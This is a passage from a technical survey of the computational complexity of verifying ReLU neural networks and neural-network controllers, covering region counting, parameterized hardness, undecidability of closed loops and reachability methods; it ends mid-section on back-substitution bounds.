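where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n things. Huchette and colleagues note that hyperplanes in general position, with no accidental coincidences, reach this bound. If n is much larger than d, the sum is close to nᵈ/d!. For 300 ReLUs it takes these values:

| Inputs | Regions, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
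| 3 | 4,500,251 |
| 5 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 300 or more | 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The network is linear within each region, so checking the specification there takes one linear program per output inequality. At a thousand linear programs per second, checking one inequality takes 45 seconds for 45,151 regions and about 230 days for 2 × 10¹⁰ regions.

An algorithm can add the lines one at a time to find the 45,151 patterns that occur, without testing all 2³⁰⁰. For each region found so far, it solves two linear programs to determine whether the next line cuts the region. For 300 lines, this takes at most about nine million linear programs. Other methods start in one region and repeatedly move to neighbouring regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists three published algorithms of this type.

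James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry turn the idea into a theorem in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. For a network with one hidden layer, m outputs and k output inequalities, their algorithm takes time at most proportional to

k · m · d² · nᵈ⁺²/d!

multiplied by the time for one linear program with d variables and slightly more than n constraints. With two inputs the power of n is four, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies this expression by 16, and each linear program also becomes slower.

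### What each further layer adds

Inside each region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of the network's inputs, so the second layer's ReLUs also switch at hyperplanes, which cut the region into smaller ones. The linear functions are different in the neighbouring region, so the hyperplanes bend at the border.

If every hidden layer has w neurons, each layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about w^d, so ℓ − 1 hidden layers produce at most about w^((ℓ−1)d) regions. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that builds the regions layer by layer. They prove that it verifies any ReLU network in time at most about w^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in N.

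The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. The bound on their number of regions is about 50³⁰, or 9 × 10⁵⁰. Huchette and colleagues list a tighter bound, which multiplies together the maximum number of regions that each layer's hyperplanes can form. Fifty hyperplanes divide five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so the bound for six layers is that number to the sixth power, or 1.8 × 10³⁸. The same 300 ReLUs in a single layer would give at most 2 × 10¹⁰ regions.

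Even the tighter bound counts many patterns that can't occur. Huchette and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs and two layers of two ReLUs, in which only ten of the 16 patterns match a region. Where both first-layer ReLUs are off, the second layer always receives zeros and can have only one pattern. Where only one is on, the first layer's output varies along a line, which the second layer's two switching points cut into three pieces, so only three of the second layer's four patterns occur.

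The exponential growth with depth is nevertheless real. A layer of four ReLUs can turn one input between 0 and 1 into a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, rises again and falls again. Huchette and colleagues give suitable weights:

F(x) = max(0, 4x) − max(0, 8x − 2) + max(0, 6.5x − 3.25) − max(0, 12.5x − 11.25)

A second such layer repeats the whole zigzag within each of the four slopes, which makes 16 slopes. Ten such layers, with 40 ReLUs in total, make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 slopes. A single hidden layer of 40 ReLUs can make at most 41.

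For networks with random weights, however, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most (Tn)ᵈ/d!, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of ReLUs in the whole network. T depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how tightly the biases cluster. If T is about 1, a six-layer network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs has about as many regions as a one-layer network of the same size.

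Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near n²/2, as their theory predicts for two dimensions, and changed little during training. They did not prove that T stays small during training, and for five inputs even the average count is 2 × 10¹⁰. Huchette and colleagues report that counting regions exactly is #P-complete, so an engineer has no known fast way to find out how many a particular network has.

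### Lattice networks

Depth does not always make the regions hard to find. Ferlez and Shoukry also study two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions by taking minimums within groups and then the maximum over the groups. An example with three linear functions and two groups is

max(min(f₁, f₂), min(f₂, f₃)).

Small ReLU networks compute the minimums and the maximum, so the whole network can have many layers. But the output can change from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. With L linear functions, these points lie on at most L(L − 1)/2 hyperplanes. Within each region between the hyperplanes, the order of the functions is fixed, so the output is the same linear function throughout.

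For a lattice network with one output and M groups, Ferlez and Shoukry prove that the running time is at most proportional to k · d · M · L²ᵈ⁺³/d! multiplied by the time to solve one linear program. With two inputs, the expression grows as L⁷, which is polynomial, but doubling L while keeping M fixed multiplies it by 128.

The experiment tested the method on random lattice networks with two inputs and between 8 and 64 linear functions. Eight functions allow at most 407 regions, and 64 allow at most 2,033,137, about 5,000 times as many. The program found slightly fewer than the maximum because the lines where f₁ = f₂, f₂ = f₃ and f₁ = f₃ all pass through one point. Its running time was almost exactly proportional to the number of regions. The same program can check a lattice controller over one step of a linear plant. The experiment supports the claim about neurons, but it does not measure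 how running time grows with the number of inputs, d, because every test network had two.

Ferlez and Shoukry warn that their theorem relates running time to the size of the network, not to how complicated its function is. A lattice network has to store every linear function that appears in its output. The slopes of the ten-layer zigzag lie on over a million different lines, so a lattice network needs that many linear functions to reproduce what 40 ReLUs compute. Converting a deep network into a lattice can therefore replace exponential verification time with exponential growth in the size of the network. Sometimes the lattice is more compact, since it stores a linear function only once even if many separate regions use it.

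### Keeping the number of inputs out of the exponent

Region enumeration takes polynomial time for any fixed d, but the exponent contains d. A much better kind of algorithm would take time f(d) multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's length, where f can be any function of d alone. A problem with such an algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in d. The table compares the two kinds of growth for n = 300, with 2ᵈ · n² as an example of the better kind:

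| Inputs d | nᵈ | 2ᵈ · n² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 × 10⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁵ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10⁶ |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 9.4 × 10¹⁰ |

Doubling the number of neurons quadruples every value in the last column, but it multiplies nᵈ by 32 for five inputs and by about a million for 20.

Theorists have no proof that verification lacks such an algorithm, so they compare it with problems for which decades of research have not produced one. The standard example is the clique problem, which is to find k nodes of a graph that are all connected to one another. Fortnow describes it as a search for mutual friends. Trying every group of k nodes in an n-node graph takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody knows an algorithm that takes f(k) times a fixed power of n.

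The W-hierarchy sorts such problems into classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. Its model problem is to decide whether turning on exactly k of a logic circuit's switches can turn on its output. In W[t], the circuits have limited depth, and every path from a switch to the output passes through at most t gates with three or more inputs. The clique problem belongs to W[1]. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1], which most theorists consider very unlikely.

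The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives sharper lower bounds. It assumes that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2ᵍ⁽ⁿ⁾ if g(n) grows more slowly than n, for example like √n. If the hypothesis is true, finding a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes time n raised to a power at least proportional to k, which rules out running times such as n^√k.

### Finding a clique with a verifier

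Froese and colleagues prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. The earlier reduction from 3-SAT doesn't establish this because it uses one input per variable, so long formulas need many inputs. The new reduction has to encode a graph of any size in a network with only k inputs.

It starts from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node. The construction has three parts:

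1. Every node gets a whole number as its label. The labels come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 is an example.
2. For each colour, a group of ReLUs outputs 1 when the input equals the label of a node of that colour. The output falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 and stays at 0 elsewhere. Three ReLUs make one such spike.
3. For each pair of colours, another group adds the two inputs. It outputs 1 when the sum equals the sum of the labels at the two ends of an edge and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4. This takes three ReLUs per edge.

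The network's output is the sum of the outputs of all the groups. With k colours, there are k groups for nodes and k(k − 1)/2 for pairs, and each group outputs at most 1.

Suppose the red nodes are labelled 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. The edges are 1–4, 4–13 and 2–13. The input (1, 4, 13) selects three nodes, so the three node groups each output 1. The red and green inputs add up to 5, which matches the edge 1–4, and the green and blue inputs add up to 17, which matches 4–13, so these two edge groups also output 1. The red and blue inputs add up to 14, but the only red–blue edge, 2–13, has the sum 15, so the red–blue group outputs 0. The total is 5. If the graph also had the edge 1–13, the total would be 6.

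The construction still works with fractional inputs, because a total above 5 requires all six groups to be positive, which puts each input within 1/8 of a label. Each sum of two inputs is then within 1/4 of the sum of their labels. Sums for different pairs are at least 1 apart, so a pair group can be positive only if the two selected nodes share an edge. The specification "the output never exceeds 5" therefore holds exactly when the graph has no clique with all three colours.

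The construction turns a graph with a million nodes and five colours into a large network with five inputs. A verifier that ran in time f(d) times a fixed power of N would therefore find cliques in time of the same form. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d, as it does for region enumeration. Requiring small or sparse weights doesn't make the problem easier, because each ReLU in the construction has only a few non-zero weights of moderate size. Approximating the network's maximum to within any constant factor is just as hard.

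The same theorem implies that checking whether one zonotope contains another is also hard in high dimensions. Zonotopes are shapes formed by adding line segments, and engineers use them to enclose the possible states of a robot or other controlled system. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the ReLUs with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights define another. The network has a positive output for some input exactly when the second zonotope does not contain the first.

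### How depth makes verification harder

A network with more layers can evaluate logic formulas that alternate more often between "and" and "or". Froese and colleagues use this to prove that verifying ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs d, so each extra layer raises this lower bound by one level of the W hierarchy.

Verification remains hard with a fixed number of inputs if the depth can grow. For example, a network with one input can test whether a formula with ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, is satisfied by setting three of them to true. The input encodes the choice of variables, so 372 stands for variables 3, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer extracts the leading digit with a staircase function built from ReLUs, the next layer extracts the second digit from what remains, and later layers evaluate the formula. Choosing k variables takes about k layers,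 so the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to ℓ, even for networks with one input.

These two results alone would still allow an exponent of d + ℓ, which is far smaller than (ℓ − 1)d for large, deep networks. Froese and colleagues rule this out by spreading the digits over several inputs. To choose 100 variables, ten inputs can carry ten digits each, and about ten layers can read them. In general, a problem with k choices needs d and ℓ of only about √k. An algorithm with exponent d + ℓ would then solve it with an exponent of about 2√k, which contradicts the hypothesis. For networks in which d and ℓ grow together, the exponent must therefore grow like their product, so enumeration is essentially optimal.

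The word "essentially" leaves room for large practical gains. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues list as an open question whether an algorithm could run in time nᶜᵈ for some c below 1. With 300 neurons (n) and five inputs (d), nᵈ is 2.4 × 10¹², and halving the exponent would reduce it to 1.6 × 10⁶.

Very narrow layers don't make deep networks easy to verify either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* encodes a whole true-or-false assignment in one input between 0 and 1. The input is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. These digits leave gaps between the valid codes, where a ReLU network's output can change gradually from one value to another. Ordinary binary wouldn't work because its first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network's output can't jump.

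Real-valued inputs can also fall between valid codes. A block with two neurons per layer, repeated once per variable, detects these inputs because it outputs zero only near valid codes. The full network has four neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the network computes a monotonic function with few pieces. The October 2026 paper does not settle the complexity for two or three neurons per layer when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

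### Easier questions and easier networks

Some questions about a network with one hidden layer avoid the problem of d in the exponent. One of them is whether the network is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Froese and colleagues cite an algorithm that decides this in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in N. Others need only polynomial time, however many inputs there are:

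| Question | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever positive? | W[1]-hard | W[ℓ−1]-hard |
| Is the network injective? | Fixed-parameter tractable in d | Not fixed-parameter tractable, unless W[1] is |
| Is the output zero everywhere? | Polynomial time | Not fixed-parameter tractable, unless W[1] is |
| Is the function convex? | Polynomial time | Not fixed-parameter tractable, unless W[1] is |

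Convexity is easy to check in a network with one hidden layer because the function can only bend at that layer's hyperplanes. A program can group the ReLUs that share a hyperplane and check that each group together bends the function upwards.

Other shortcuts come from designing the network for verification. In an input-convex network, no weight after the first layer is negative, which makes the output a convex function of the inputs. A convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, so a verifier can check that the output never exceeds a limit by running the network only at the corners. A box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, or 32 for five inputs, regardless of the network's depth.

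For the same class, Froese and colleagues show how to compute Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast the output can change as the input changes. Their method needs 2d linear programs if distance is the sum of the changes to all inputs, and 2ᵈ if it is the largest single change. But these networks can represent only convex functions, and many useful control rules are not convex.

### Controllers and image networks

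Controllers often have few inputs, so region counting gives far smaller bounds for them than for networks that take images as input. The table gives the layer-by-layer bound for the controllers timed by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, for ACAS Xu, and for a network of the same shape as ACAS Xu that takes 28-by-28-pixel MNIST images. Only three of the cruise controller's five inputs count toward the bound because the other two are constants.

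| Network | Varying inputs | Hidden layers | Regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 of 64 | 4.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Cruise control | 3 | 5 of 20 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 3 of 100 | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 of 50 | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| Digit classifier | 784 | 6 of 50 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

These bounds do not predict running time in seconds. CLIPPER verified the cart controller over a thousand times faster than one of the navigation controllers, although the cart's bound is more than a hundred million times larger. The plants and horizons differ, and verifiers check many regions at once instead of one by one.

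For the digit classifier, the bound is the number of all activation patterns, 2³⁰⁰. Once a network has at least as many inputs as neurons in each layer, counting regions by dimension does not lower the bound. A narrow specification can still help. If it allows only blends of three fixed images, the inputs lie in a plane and d is effectively 2.

If every pixel may change slightly, the number of unstable neurons is a more useful parameter than the number of inputs. The verifier only has to try the activation patterns of these neurons, so verification is fixed-parameter tractable in their number, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

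When a controller has few inputs, the exponent in the verification time is low only if the network also has few layers. Unrolling the cruise controller's loop over its 50 steps turns its five hidden layers into at least 250.

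## What changes when the network steers a physical system

Unrolling a loop into one network requires a fixed number of control steps. If the loop can run for any number of steps, no finite network describes all of its behaviour. In that case, no algorithm can decide for every such loop whether it ever reaches a bad state.

### Loops without a time limit

Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a plant that only returns the controller's output as the next state. Their controllers are ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and each loop starts from a single known state. They show that such a loop can run any computer program.

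The programs run on a two-counter machine, a computer whose only memory is two counters that hold whole numbers. Apart from "stop", it has three instructions: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter unless it is already 0, and jump to a given line if a counter is 0. These instructions are enough to run any program, though very slowly, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether the machine ever stops.

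The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters, c₀ and c₁. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. The network has to recognise which line the machine has reached. For line i, three ReLUs compute

a = max(0, p − i + 1) − 2 · max(0, p − i) + max(0, p − i − 1),

which is 1 if p = i and 0 for every other whole number p. Formulas such as these then carry out the instruction on a counter c:

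| Instruction on line i | New line number | New counter |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c | p + a | c + a |
| Subtract 1 from c | p + a | max(0, c − a) |
| Jump to line j if c = 0 | p + a + (j − i − 1) · max(0, a − c) | c |

If a is 0, these formulas all leave p and c unchanged. The network computes every line of the program in parallel, with one block of neurons for each of the q instructions besides "stop". One block outputs the new state and the other q − 1 output the old one. The last layer adds up the blocks' outputs and subtracts the old state q − 1 times.

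Take this three-line program:

- Line 0: add 1 to c₀.
- Line 1: if c₁ is 0, jump to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

From (0, 0, 0), the loop moves through (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on. It never reaches line 2, because c₁ stays at 0. If line 1 tests c₀ instead, the loop reaches line 2 after two steps, at (2, 1, 0). If "p = 2" is the bad state, a verifier that worked for every loop would have to predict whether any given program stops. Simulation can't do this, because a program still running after a billion steps may stop on the next one.

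Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one wide hidden layer can replace the six. This version spreads each instruction over seven control steps and needs more inputs for longer programs.

The counters can grow without limit, unlike speeds and positions, but limiting their range doesn't restore decidability, because a number between 0 and 1 can store any amount of information in its digits. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1991 proof of this by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag for networks whose neurons cut off their outputs at 0 and 1. Limiting the number of digits does restore decidability, because the loop then has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one. But three 32-bit numbers already allow 2⁹⁶ states, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

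### Finding violations but not proofs

For a broad class of plants, Schilling and Zimmermann describe an algorithm that stops and answers "yes" whenever the loop can reach a bad state, but may run forever when the loop can't. Problems with such an algorithm are called semi-decidable.

A region contains infinitely many starting states, so the algorithm can't simulate the loop from each one and has to treat them together. It represents each real number as an infinite string of binary digits. For each number of steps k, it builds a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, that reads the digits of two loop states side by side. The automaton accepts the pair if k steps of the loop lead from the first state to the second. The algorithm then checks whether any accepted pair leads from a starting state to a bad state. If none does, it moves on to k + 1.

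This works for plants that switch between several sets of linear equations, a form that can describe adaptive cruise control. If such a loop can crash, the search will eventually find the crash. But no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe loop. If one could, running it alongside the search for crashes would decide every case, which is impossible.

### Unrolling a fixed number of steps

If the plant advances in discrete steps and its equations are piecewise linear, limiting verification to T steps makes the problem decidable. The verifier makes T copies of the controller and plant, and feeds the state from each copy into the next. A certificate for a violation records, at each step, whether each ReLU is active and which piece of the plant's equations applies. Solving one linear program checks the certificate, so deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because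 the case with one step and a trivial plant is the single-network verification problem, which is NP-hard.

This argument counts the horizon in steps. It no longer works if the problem description gives only the digits of T.

Verification over a long horizon can still take a long time even though the problem is in NP. For a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of w neurons, the bound on the number of regions was about w^((ℓ−1)d), and unrolling the loop over T steps multiplies the exponent by T. Suppose that at every step, each set of states lies across three linear pieces of the loop. An exact analysis splits each set into three and follows the parts separately, so it has 9 sets after two steps, 59,049 after ten and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, after 20. At a thousand linear programs per second, checking each of these 3.5 billion sets once takes about 40 days.

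Even a loop with a single state variable can have this many pieces if each step applies a zigzag function with three slopes. Many loops have far fewer. A good controller brings different runs closer together, and the set stops splitting once all of it fits inside one piece.

### Merging sets

Splitting also occurs when a controller chooses from a short list of commands. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studied the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in a closed loop. Every second, the controller picks one of five turn rates, so each box of states can lead to five boxes a second later, one per command. A 20-second encounter could produce 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion.

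The team therefore allowed at most five boxes at a time. Whenever there were more, their program merged the two closest boxes with the same command into the smallest box that contains both. With this limit, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

A merged box also contains states that the system never reaches, and some of these may be collisions. To keep the boxes small, Clavière and colleagues divided the starting conditions into 198,764 cells, with 629 arcs for the other aircraft's position and 316 ranges for its heading on each arc. Where the proof failed, the program cut the cell into eight and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, it had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting conditions. For the rest, the failed proof could mean either that a collision was possible or that the boxes were too large.

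With the same networks, the difficulty varied greatly with the direction from which the other aircraft approached. When it came from the front left or front right, the program covered only about 75% of the starting conditions and took around 50,000 seconds per stretch of the circle. For other directions, it took about 1,000 seconds or less per stretch.

### How the error grows

Even without merging, approximate methods add states at every step. For example, if a plant adds the control input to its state, x(k) = x(k−1) + u(k), and the controller outputs u = −x/2, each step halves the state. Runs that start between −1 and 1 are therefore within a millionth of zero after 20 steps.

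Suppose a verifier separately bounds the controller's output u between −½ and ½, then adds this range to the range of x. This bounds the new state between −1.5 and 1.5. Repeating the calculation multiplies the range by 1.5 at every step, so after 20 steps it runs from −3,325 to 3,325. The range grows because adding the two ranges ignores the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) keeps this information by bounding the control input between two linear functions of the state. For the halving loop, such bounds would be exact. But the shape used to store the sets can still cause errors. If a plant with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, a square of states keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice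 its area. A verifier that stores only upright boxes therefore doubles the area at every step, and after 20 steps its box is about a million times too large.

With a ReLU controller in the loop, these errors reinforce one another. A larger set of states makes more neurons unstable, which loosens the bounds on the control input and enlarges the next set.

Everett and colleagues compared their linear-programming method with an earlier one based on semidefinite programming, which takes more computation but gives tighter bounds. They tested both on a system with two state variables, position and velocity, steered by a network with two layers of five ReLUs. They measured the error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of a box around simulated states, minus 1.

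| Method | Starting set | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Whole | 0.63 | 848 |
| Linear programming | 16 parts | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Semidefinite programming | Whole | 20.31 | 206 |
| Semidefinite programming | 16 parts | 347.14 | 19.35 |

The system had to avoid a forbidden zone and reach a target within five steps. Of the four methods, only linear programming on the whole starting set failed to prove that it would. Dividing the set into 16 parts cut the error by a factor of more than 40 and took about 16 times as long.

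This exchange takes more computing time as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each variable's range into four gives 16 parts for two variables and 4,096 for six. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, the linear-programming method took 4.89 seconds to compute sets for 12 steps. Repeating that for 4,096 parts would take about five and a half hours. Everett and colleagues list how error accumulates over many steps as an open problem.

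### Plants that move continuously

Physical systems also move between control steps, and a verifier that checks only at those steps can miss a collision. In the ACAS Xu problem, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. Head-on, they approach each other at 1,300 feet per second, so one could cross the other's 1,000-foot-wide collision circle between two checks a second apart.

Clavière and colleagues use validated simulation to cover the time in between. For a box of starting states and a short time interval, the program computes a box that contains every solution of the plant's differential equation throughout the interval, and a tighter box that contains every solution at the end of it. The next interval starts from the tighter box. The program used ten intervals per control step.

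These boxes only approximate the solutions. No exact method works for all nonlinear plants, because deciding which states they can reach is undecidable in general, even without a neural network.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, describe a way to analyse controller and plant with the same program. They use the fact that the sigmoid function σ satisfies a simple differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input sum z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then g(0) = ½, g(1) = σ(z), and

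g′(t) = z · g(t) · (1 − g(t)).

Solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the neuron's output. Verisig converts the whole network this way, layer by layer, and joins it to the plant's equations. Flow*, an existing program for differential equations, then computes bounds on the combined system's behaviour.

### When sigmoid controllers are decidable

Ivanov and colleagues also prove a result about exact verification of the network alone. If a sigmoid network has one hidden layer and bounded inputs, an algorithm can decide whether it meets a specification built from polynomials. The proof requires certain exponentials of the input bounds and biases to be rational numbers, but tiny changes to the network can ensure this.

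The proof replaces each input y with a new variable z = e^(−y). A neuron such as

1/(1 + e^(−3y₁ − 2y₂)) becomes 1/(1 + z₁³ · z₂²).

No exponential of an unknown remains, so Tarski's algorithm for polynomial statements can decide the question. With a second hidden layer, the outputs of the first layer appear in the exponent, so the substitution no longer works. For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues show that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

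The unconditional result does not extend to many steps of a closed loop because, with a linear plant, two control steps of a controller with one hidden layer already form a network with two hidden layers.

The program dReach does not need the conjecture because it allows a small error δ in every constraint, but it could handle only a few dozen variables in the team's examples. The team instead used Flow*, which handled networks with a few hundred neurons per layer but does not guarantee an answer.

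They tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Analyzing all the starting positions together led to large errors because the controller acts very differently from different positions, so they divided the range into 13 parts. Verisig proved the specification for 12 of them in about three hours in total. In the remaining part, they found a starting position from which the car violated the specification.

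Verifying a quadrotor controller with eight possible commands took about seven and a half hours for starting positions in a square ten centimetres wide. Over 30 steps, eight commands allow 8³⁰, or about 10²⁷, sequences. The analysis finished because the runs from each small part of the square followed far fewer sequences than that.

### Linear plants with lattice controllers

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) shows that verification takes polynomial time per step when a lattice network controls a linear plant whose equations do not change over time. Lattice networks are built from minimums and maximums of linear functions.

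If the controller has one output, L linear functions and M groups, and the plant has d state variables, the smallest box around all possible next states takes time at most proportional to

d² · M · L²ᵈ⁺³/d!

multiplied by the time for one linear program. The method finds the controller's linear regions and computes where the loop sends each one. For a fixed d this is polynomial, as it was for the lattice network alone, but the power of L rises from seven for two state variables to 15 for six.

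Computing the exact set of next states takes longer. The theorem's bound contains an additional factor of L to the power 2ᵈ⁺¹, which is L⁸ for two state variables and L¹²⁸ for six.

Both bounds apply to one step. If the exact set is tracked over more steps, the number of pieces can multiply again, because each piece may split at every step. With 16 linear functions and two state variables, one step can produce 7,261 pieces, and three steps about 4 × 10¹¹. Replacing the set with an enclosing box after each step avoids this growth but adds error.

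Ferlez and Shoukry's program, L-TLLBox, bounds the controller's output over a box of states and accepts the result if the range is narrow enough. Otherwise it halves every side of the box, which makes 2ᵈ smaller boxes in d dimensions, and tries again on each. It can therefore handle many linear regions at once if the controller's output varies little across them.

They compared L-TLLBox with NNV, a general verifier from Vanderbilt University, on 40 lattice networks with 8, 16, 24 or 32 linear functions. Each network steered a random plant with two state variables for three steps. Both programs ran on a single processor core with a limit of four days per problem. L-TLLBox solved all 40 problems. NNV solved the ten smallest and one with 16 linear functions, which took it about 39 hours and L-TLLBox 25 seconds.

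This is strong evidence that a program designed for lattice networks can exploit structure that a general program misses. NNV received the same networks in a fully connected format, where the lattice structure appears only as a large number of zero weights. L-TLLBox's final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so its speed did not come from consistently looser results.

However, the factor of more than 5,000 comes from a single problem, and on the smallest network tested the factor was 32. All plants had two state variables and all runs had three steps, so the experiment does not show how either program scales to more variables or longer horizons. The networks were also random. An engineer choosing an architecture would want to compare a trained lattice controller with an ordinary ReLU controller for the same task, each verified by the program that suits it best.

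### Certificates instead of horizons

A certificate can prove safety for unlimited time without following the loop step by step. One kind is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is positive at every bad state.
- Wherever B is at most 0, it is still at most 0 one step later.

A run that starts with B at or below 0 can then never reach a bad state. A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases with each step.

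For the loop that halves its state, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function, which two ReLUs can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each step reduces its value from |x| to |x|/2 unless x is 0, so a single comparison covers every step. The verifier that bounded the controller separately could not even show that the state stays between −1 and 1.

If the plant is piecewise linear and the certificate is a ReLU network, the conditions can be checked by verifying a single combined network. This network contains the controller, one step of the plant and two copies of the certificate, one each for the states before and after the step. Its depth does not depend on how long the system runs. But the conditions must hold throughout a region of the state space, including states that no run from the starting set would reach. A region this wide makes many neurons unstable, and the number of parts of it that a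 verifier may have to examine grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Verification also requires finding the certificate, usually by training a second network. If a certificate fails the check, the loop may still be safe, and a different certificate may prove it. Some safe ReLU loops have no barrier function that a ReLU network with rational weights can represent. If every safe loop had one, a program could find it by checking each such network in turn. Running that program alongside Schilling and Zimmermann's search for violations would decide whether any given ReLU loop is safe, which no algorithm can do.

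Ladner and colleagues describe the two sets of certificate problems in VNN-COMP 2026. The cersyve benchmark covers safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network includes the plant, the controller and the safety constraints, and has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. A verifier has to prove, for the entire bounded state region, that the certificate's safe set satisfies the constraints and that no step from a state in the safe set leads outside it. The 12 instances had a combined time limit of about 0.3 hours, or roughly 90 seconds each.

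The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns Lyapunov functions for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring of states in which the Lyapunov function V lies between two given values. The time limits average less than half a minute per instance.

LSNC-ReLU avoids the trigonometric functions in the quadrotor's equations by replacing the plant with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and Ivanov and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that it is unclear how properties of such a substitute relate to the real plant. The proof could also hold for the real plant if V decreased by a clear margin at every step and someone proved that the imitation's error was too small to cancel that decrease.

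Neither benchmark goes beyond six state variables, half as many as a full quadrotor model has.

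## What verification algorithms cost, step by step

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound: they bound the network's output over a set of inputs and split the set if the bound is too loose. Their running time is therefore

total time = number of subproblems × cost of bounding one subproblem.

For the main methods, the time needed to compute bounds can be worked out from the network's size, and the papers that introduced these methods often state it. The number of subproblems depends on the weights and the specification as well as the network's size, and the only known upper limit on it is usually exponential.

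### Interval bounds

The fastest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the upper bound on a neuron's input sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of the neuron feeding into it and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds the products. For the lower bound, it swaps the two bounds. A network with ℓ layers of w neurons has about ℓw² weights, and the method uses each weight twice, so it takes about as long as running the network twice.

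*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the cost as O(n) per layer. But its formula multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the time per layer grows with the number of weights, w², not the number of neurons.

Interval bounds ignore how neurons depend on one another, and the error grows with depth. For example, a layer without activation functions might turn (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Two such layers in a row double both inputs, so ten layers turn inputs between −1 and 1 into outputs between −32 and 32. Interval bounds double the range at every layer, giving −1,024 to 1,024.

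### Back-substitution

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps track of these dependencies by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the network's inputs. For a ReLU network, it finds an upper bound on a neuron's input sum in four steps:

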